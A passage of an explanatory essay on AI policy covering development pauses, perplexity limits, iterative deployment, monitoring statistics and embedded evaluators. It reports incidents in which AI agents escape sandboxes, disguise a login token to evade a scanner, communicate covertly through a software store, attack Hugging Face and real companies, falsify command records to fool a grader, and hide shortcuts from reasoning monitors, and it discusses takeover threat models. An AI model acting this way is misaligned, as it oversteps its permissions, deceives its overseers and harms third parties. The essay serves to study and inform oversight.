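| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Delaying the training run by six weeks, by contrast, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The company's researchers keep working during the delay, so the run starts with better methods. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view and the estimate can both be right, since a company that delays may lose much of its lead over competitors while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. All these estimates come from one group's model of a process that nobody has yet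 observed, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement of the pause. A commenter named Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

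The AI Futures Project would make companies wait much longer, perhaps nine months, before using a new model for research. When progress speeds up, this lag becomes more restrictive because the models that companies may use fall further behind the newest ones, whereas a safety margin measured in months protects people less. The lag also delays when a model could sabotage the research and give its successor its own aims. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have little reason to object, because the rule would hardly matter if they are right.

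Auditors would have to know when a model finished training and what the company was using it for. The date is easy to check if the rule defines what counts as a new model. If a company could keep improving a nine-month-old model without restarting the waiting period, it would soon have what was effectively a new model. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in smaller steps. Someone would have to measure capabilities to prevent this, and the wait would then depend on the tests it was supposed to replace. The rule would work better if it covered every new version, as Lifland's calculation assumes.

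Even a rule without loopholes would not settle what should happen on day 91, when the wait ends. If the company may then use the model regardless of what it has learned, the wait provides no assurance that the model is safe. If an agency can extend the wait when it finds a problem, somebody must judge the evidence, as in a safety case. The wait still helps, because it gives evaluators two or three months with a model before it begins to affect the development of later models.

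### A limit on perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to measure the models themselves. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the essay came with the data on pretraining loss discussed earlier. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in a different form, as *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. (This assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.)

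Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that possibly nobody is testing for them. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

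OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of limits eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would loosen the limits as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

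Perplexity is an appealing measure because a developer can calculate it for any base model without guessing which dangerous task to test. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who calls it a natural metric for setting limits. Comparing companies is harder, because models read text in pieces called tokens and each company divides text differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 140, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 280, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is indeed easy, because a regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

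Kaplan's objections are more serious. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on an index of overall ability, while o3 scored 149. Loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model.

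His third objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. As an Anthropic executive, Kaplan has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the GPT-4.5 example does not depend on trusting him.

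Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game perplexity. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z, yet it would predict ordinary text badly. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a safety case, because it is at least a definite number, and they think a limit would do some good alongside other measures. A company would have to sabotage its score deliberately, and an auditor who could inspect the training process might catch it.

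In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to limits that apply to models rather than research. He argues that a company waiting at the limit could keep discovering better algorithms, and would make a large jump when the limit rose. Lorica reports that Anthropic has the same worry. A cap on research computing power or a lag on research use would restrain some of that work.

Choosing the limit raises the measurement problem again. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is detached from tests a company can act on, and that nobody knows the lowest level a model could reach. Without a validated capability model, nobody can tell whether a limit of 0.70 is far too strict or already too loose. The condition for lifting the limit is equally uncertain, because somebody must decide whether the new monitors work on models more capable than any they have been tried on.

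Kaplan would add other measures: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to what people fear, but they are also the kind of abilities that Kinniment and colleagues find increasingly hard to measure, and a model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide that ability. Companies would therefore have to choose between a precise number that is a poor guide to danger and more relevant measures they cannot yet trust.

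### Who should set the pace?

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that private companies should not decide the rules alone and that democratic governments must ultimately set them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By November, OpenAI's chief scientist was asking developers to agree on limits among themselves.

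In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if its leaders mean well. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. In September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Bank supervisors can restrain banks because the law requires banks to admit them, but a company can dismiss evaluators it chose to invite.

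This objection is strong against voluntary limits, because Anthropic can abandon its 14-day wait as easily as it dropped its promise to pause. It is weaker against the legislation that Amodei outlined in November, after Karpf wrote. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from liability. Neither position obviously favours Anthropic. But the draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers would make it much harder to block a model than the "unacceptable risk" standard in Amodei's essay. Which standard the company lobbies for will be better evidence of its intentions than either text.

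Once they are law, fixed limits leave companies less room for influence, because an auditor can check a percentage or a date without accepting a company's view of its own model. The AI Futures Project adds that fixed limits are harder for a government to abuse. An official who wanted to punish a company could find fault with its safety case, but a limit on computing power would apply equally to its rivals. Companies would still lobby over the numbers, and nobody can show that 70% or 90 days is the right limit.

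American rules would not bind China. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, Beijing described the call as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so Beijing may have been rejecting that framing more than the idea of limits. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he thought it would let China catch up. In his November essay, Amodei nonetheless welcomed a White House step towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

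The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. If that is right, the United States could wait 60 to 90 days without China's agreement and still keep its lead, and might use the time to make its models harder to steal. It would lose that lead if it waited the many years that Lifland thinks researchers need. The United States would therefore have to loosen a limit it had adopted alone as China got close, even if companies still had no convincing safety case.

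## Can gradual deployment and monitoring supply the missing evidence?

Slower development gives researchers more time to gather safety evidence, but supporters of iterative deployment think much of that evidence can come only from people using AI systems, first a few and then many. OpenAI is the best-known defender of this approach.

### Learning from each release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers would learn little about the dangerous system from weaker ones, and it would make sense to treat every system more cautiously than its abilities seemed to require, as OpenAI did when it first withheld GPT-2. The company now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn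 from the current one. It also wants to give society time to adapt.

The argument works only if progress comes in small enough steps that lessons carry over from one model to the next. Failures must also be reversible, so that the company can withdraw a model before the damage becomes permanent. On the first condition, OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. On the second, it says it may restrict a model to trusted users or controlled settings if the risks become unacceptable.

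OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this worked with a model built to run unattended for very long periods. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to a company chat channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated computer on which it ran, and then posted its results on GitHub. Another time, a security scanner stopped it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

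Earlier models had given up at such obstacles, and OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

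Using the model did reveal a fault that the tests had missed, but OpenAI could not fully undo the result. By the time it closed the GitHub post, which it did quickly, other entrants had already seen the model's method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The method was a harmless way to train small language models, but instructions for making a pathogen would have been just as hard to take back.

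### Resilience and "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction forecasts, make a broader case for adapting to problems as they appear. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric power. Similarly, developers have to turn new AI methods into products, and organisations then have to change how they work.

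They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because tests in these areas have misled people before. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly revealed the diagnosis during testing.

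Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this slowness also makes failures reversible, because organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before they considered letting it run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would protect institutions such as the free press, build up technical expertise, and fund early-warning systems and defences against known risks. They think these measures would help however AI develops. They are more cautious in supporting competition and openly released models, which they accept could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

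Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because attackers do not need to make the organisational changes that slow adoption in places such as hospitals. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) accepts this, and its case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. It notes that programs far better than any person at finding certain software flaws have been freely available for years, and that defenders made them standard tools. It calls for similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, and for better screening of orders for synthetic biological materials.

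The weakness of this plan is that it gives defenders little time. Narayanan and Kapoor think the public gets access to frontier abilities within a few months, which is too soon for a hospital to replace its computer systems. They also admit that governments have done little to prepare. Holding back a dangerous model for a few months would give defenders a head start, and they accept that such restrictions might help in the short run.

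### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose a system has a fixed probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Uses without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
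|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

In October 2026, for example, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions in a Utah pilot without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, it could still be 0.6%. If they found one serious error in those 500 cases, the rate could be about 0.95%.

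Those rates would be alarming for chemotherapy, but they are easier to accept here because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a patient who reacts badly can usually stop using them.

The rule also makes "small steps" precise. After *n* clean uses, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, so another *n* uses should produce no more than about three failures on average. A company that doubles its use at each stage can keep to that limit at any scale. But if it goes from 10,000 clean test sessions to 10 million public ones, it could face about 3,000 failures. Three failures may be acceptable while learning if each is a bad acne prescription, but not if each is a catastrophe, and expanding more slowly doesn't help much with that.

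Rare failures also take too long to rule out. To show that an error occurs less than once in a million prescriptions, Nolla would need 3 million without that error, which would take about 58 years at 1,000 a week. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 342,000 years without a catastrophic failure to show that it meets the aviation standard of one in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that someone who knows only that a program has run for a given time without failing can give it only about an even chance of running that long again. Aircraft makers avoid this problem by relying mainly on evidence about the design.

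### Why Waymo can count its failures

Learning from use is much better suited to driverless cars, because ordinary crashes are common. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles. In 270 million miles, they would have 810, and Waymo's cars would have about 146. Chance would usually shift a count of 146 by no more than about 24, so the true reduction would very probably be between 79% and 85%. Waymo did the analysis itself, and a bad choice of comparison could affect the result more than chance, but luck is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large.

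The same mileage provides much less evidence about deaths. A little more than one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so one would expect only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, which is too few for a precise comparison.

Waymo can also withdraw part of its service. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and its cars continued to run on city streets.

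### Why the rule is weaker for frontier models

The sample size *n* has to count only opportunities for the failure in question. A popular chatbot can have 3 million conversations in a day, but if one user in 100,000 wants help with a biological weapon, 3 million conversations with different users would include only about 30 relevant ones. Even if the model helped in none of those 30, its true rate of helping with such requests could still be as high as 10%.

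Conversations with a deployed model are also not independent trials. Every copy of the model has the same weaknesses, so a trick that gets past the safeguards in one conversation will probably work in thousands of others once somebody posts it online. A million conversations without an incident before anyone finds the trick are therefore weak evidence that the next million will be safe.

The system also keeps changing. A new model has no record, and its predecessor's record is relevant only as far as the two behave alike. One release can also change the next, because people publish a model's output and developers train later models on it. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, simulated this process with a small model and three kinds of planning problem. They repeatedly trained the next version of the model on the correct solutions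 from the previous one. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many problems of two kinds and five times as many of the third.

Corrêa and colleagues proved that this amounts to reinforcement learning in which whoever selects the solutions sets the reward. In their experiment, an automatic checker selected them. After a public release, users select solutions by deciding what to share, and they may share answers that only look right. The experiment did not measure safety, but it gives a reason to expect gradual deployment to change models in ways their developers did not choose.

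The rule does not work at all for an irreversible loss of control, because the record would be clean until the first failure, after which there would be no second trial.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Several incidents in 2026 tested whether companies notice failures and correct them in time. In the most serious one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

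OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in which agents had to exploit flaws in software. Most agents were supposed to work alone, in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents had learned during training in May to leave each other messages in the store and to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team saw signs of both that month. When the store crashed in early July, the leaders handling the crash did not realise what the agents had been doing. Their staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

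OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents divided up work, recruited one another and sometimes gave up their own tasks to help the group. When agents share discoveries, running a thousand of them is closer to running one large trial than a thousand independent ones.

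Many of these agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but believed that an automatic grader would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

On 11 July the agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The attack slowed the next day, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm didn't go off until 19 July, when agents were also gaining control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events a day later.

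That same day, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. This may well have been true of that deployment. The attack came from evaluations, where the company had not turned on the monitors that read models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test.

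These findings are encouraging about released products, but the agents did their damage before any release. A company that treats deployment as starting with its first customers will miss the stage when a model is most capable and has the fewest safeguards. OpenAI paused some training after the incident and now requires monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

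### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Irregular, an outside evaluator, had built the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

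A fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but the rate was low mainly because the conditions for the behaviour rarely arose. When Anthropic later built a simulated test with a similar mistake in its setup, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. An average over ordinary use would not have revealed this, and the company's audits before release did not either.

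Anthropic learned something from investigating real failures that it had not learned from its tests. It first attributed the incidents mostly to operational mistakes, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

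Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful action in about 30% of attempts. That suggests progress, though both took it only after stating, correctly, that the test was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about using the result to predict how they would behave on the real internet.

### How much do monitors miss?

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring misses some failures. If monitors detect a fraction *d* of failures, then *n* uses without a detected failure put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/(*dn*). Monitors that detect half of all failures therefore give a limit twice as high as monitors that detect every failure.

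*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes how *d* can fall unintentionally. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone monitoring the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If a monitor caught only the shortcuts the model mentioned, the upper limit would rise from about 3.4/*n* to 4.7/*n*.

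That change is modest, but the formula treats hidden failures as no worse than visible ones. A model under pressure to hide misconduct might hide the worst of it. Google cites the accident to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. This leaves developers in an awkward position, because when a monitor finds a fault, the natural response is to train the model not to show it.

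A monitor can also misinterpret the evidence it has. When Anthropic ran new monitors on its incidents, the kind that reviews a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues found that some agents at OpenAI had altered the evidence of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, the agents had made the record show one command while the computer ran another. These were small experiments aimed at the automatic grader, but human investigators would read the same records.

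### Early warning or lucky escape?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the reaction was fierce. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so companies should invest more in such methods and be liable for what their agents do.

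They also admit that in 2025 they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at things like hacking. These concessions are significant because the earlier essay placed most of the risk in deployment, where slow adoption was supposed to provide protection.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, draws nearly the opposite lesson. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra compares the attack with the simple cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, and says the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and might then corrupt its monitoring and later models. On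 this view, the attack may have been the last clear warning, because the agents were trying to fool a grader and could have hidden far more from people if they had tried.

"More than halfway" is an impression, and there is no scale to check it against. But Cotra is right that the visible incidents are a biased sample. Companies can count only the failures they have found, and they are least likely to catch the agents that hide best. The 2026 incidents therefore can't show that skilful misconduct would be detected, though they are good evidence that clumsy misconduct is.

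Luck also helped limit the damage. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when researchers re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on. The attack on Hugging Face slowed a week before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, so the monitoring did not cause the slowdown. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that companies have since added monitoring and hardened their sandboxes, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. That reply is convincing for failures like these, which a company could survive and study, but it gives no assurance about a failure that stays hidden until people can no longer stop it.

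## Which rules would produce better evidence?

Who is allowed to look for a hidden failure partly determines whether anyone finds it. Three outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face for six days because OpenAI invited them, and the company was free to refuse. Supporters of a halt, pacing or gradual deployment could all benefit from more investigations like that one, since each policy eventually requires somebody to judge the evidence. They disagree about whether investigators should first find out what is happening inside the companies or check what the companies say about it.

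### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

In September 2026, people in the industry were discussing how outsiders could verify promises to slow down, or audit companies' safety cases. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this gets the order wrong, because an auditor needs a precise claim to check and companies don't make such claims about loss of control. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the model to do well on those tests. It is also hard to set an upper bound on the risk, even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether recursive self-improvement will suddenly produce far more capable systems.

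If a company says that it monitors its agents for misconduct, almost nothing an auditor found could prove the claim false. The company might instead say that a monitor reads the reasoning of every agent with internet access, and that staff review each serious alert within 30 minutes. An auditor could check that against the logs. But somebody first has to discover that internet access and response times are the details that matter.

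Cotra thinks that permanently reducing the risk will probably require technical standards that bind every company, including those in other countries. Writing good standards requires knowing how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well their efforts work. No company's public claims adequately cover all of these questions. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish much more, and outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risk and find creative ways to test them, as scientists do. The investigators would then publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers could reach their own conclusions.

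Cotra expects three benefits from this openness. First, companies could copy one another's safety methods. Law and custom make it hard for them to share details privately, so their researchers read competitors' published reports, which rarely contain enough detail to be useful. Second, scientists outside the industry could help set standards. They would suffer from a loss of control as much as anyone but gain less than company employees from going faster, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Third, readers could judge whether an evaluator had investigated carefully or gone easy on the company, which they can't do if it publishes only a verdict.

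Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, admits that investigators cannot publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will want to protect their intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Readers also have to trust that evaluators are not lying outright.

Intellectual property soon proved a serious problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published six weeks after Cotra's essay, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. They still can't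 form their own view, which matters because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This conflicts with the first of Cotra's benefits, because details that help a competitor copy a safety method may also help it build more capable models. The conflict is probably strongest for evidence about the pace of research. A description of how a company monitors its agents should be easier to publish.

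### The case for auditing now

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims now, building on the practice of independent auditors in other high-stakes industries. If companies' own claims are too vague, evaluators can write better ones. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

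- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect any reasoning about it.

An auditor could disprove the third claim with a single transcript but could not prove it with any number of clean ones. The fourth is harder to test because someone has to produce subversive reasoning realistic enough to challenge the monitors.

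Other useful claims can be checked without new science. An auditor who asked which activities OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered could have found in an afternoon that the monitors were off during the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

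Auditors who are given a list of claims may check only what is on it. Before the attack, hardly anyone would have thought to write a claim that agents were not leaving each other messages in a software store. An open-ended investigation is more likely to find that kind of problem, but once investigators have found it, auditors can check every other company for it. Cotra's objection is therefore much stronger against a scheme that certifies models as safe than against one that checks whether companies do what they say they do.

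### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Both kinds of work require access. Embedded evaluators spend weeks or months inside a company and see systems that outsiders normally don't. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give them ongoing "employee-like access" so they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models.

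Anthropic brought in a team of six from METR in October. The team can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

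*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic's earlier terms were much stricter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing.

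OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

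| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
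| Limits on publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions, and must attest to what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

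The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most damaging restriction. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and these terms would have barred Transluce from publishing what it learned from testing that model.

Limits on assessors' contact with employees also matter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might deter the employees with the most to say. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it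 expects to deepen these relationships.

### Are they like bank supervisors?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

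METR's published work suggests that these ties have not made it uncritical. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other faults, it found that a staff survey the company relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator trying to please its host would probably not have published this. The objection about authority still stands, though, because Anthropic could ignore the criticism.

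Embedded evaluators such as METR can publish much of what they find, but they lack bank supervisors' power to order changes. However, the public seldom sees what bank supervisors find, and their power does not guarantee that banks fix problems. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review. An AI regulator could require publication of findings and set a deadline for fixing each fault.

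Congress could at least stop letting companies decide whether to invite outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

### What existing rules and proposals require

Two state laws already deal with evidence about frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

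New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban, leaving a law about what developers must disclose.

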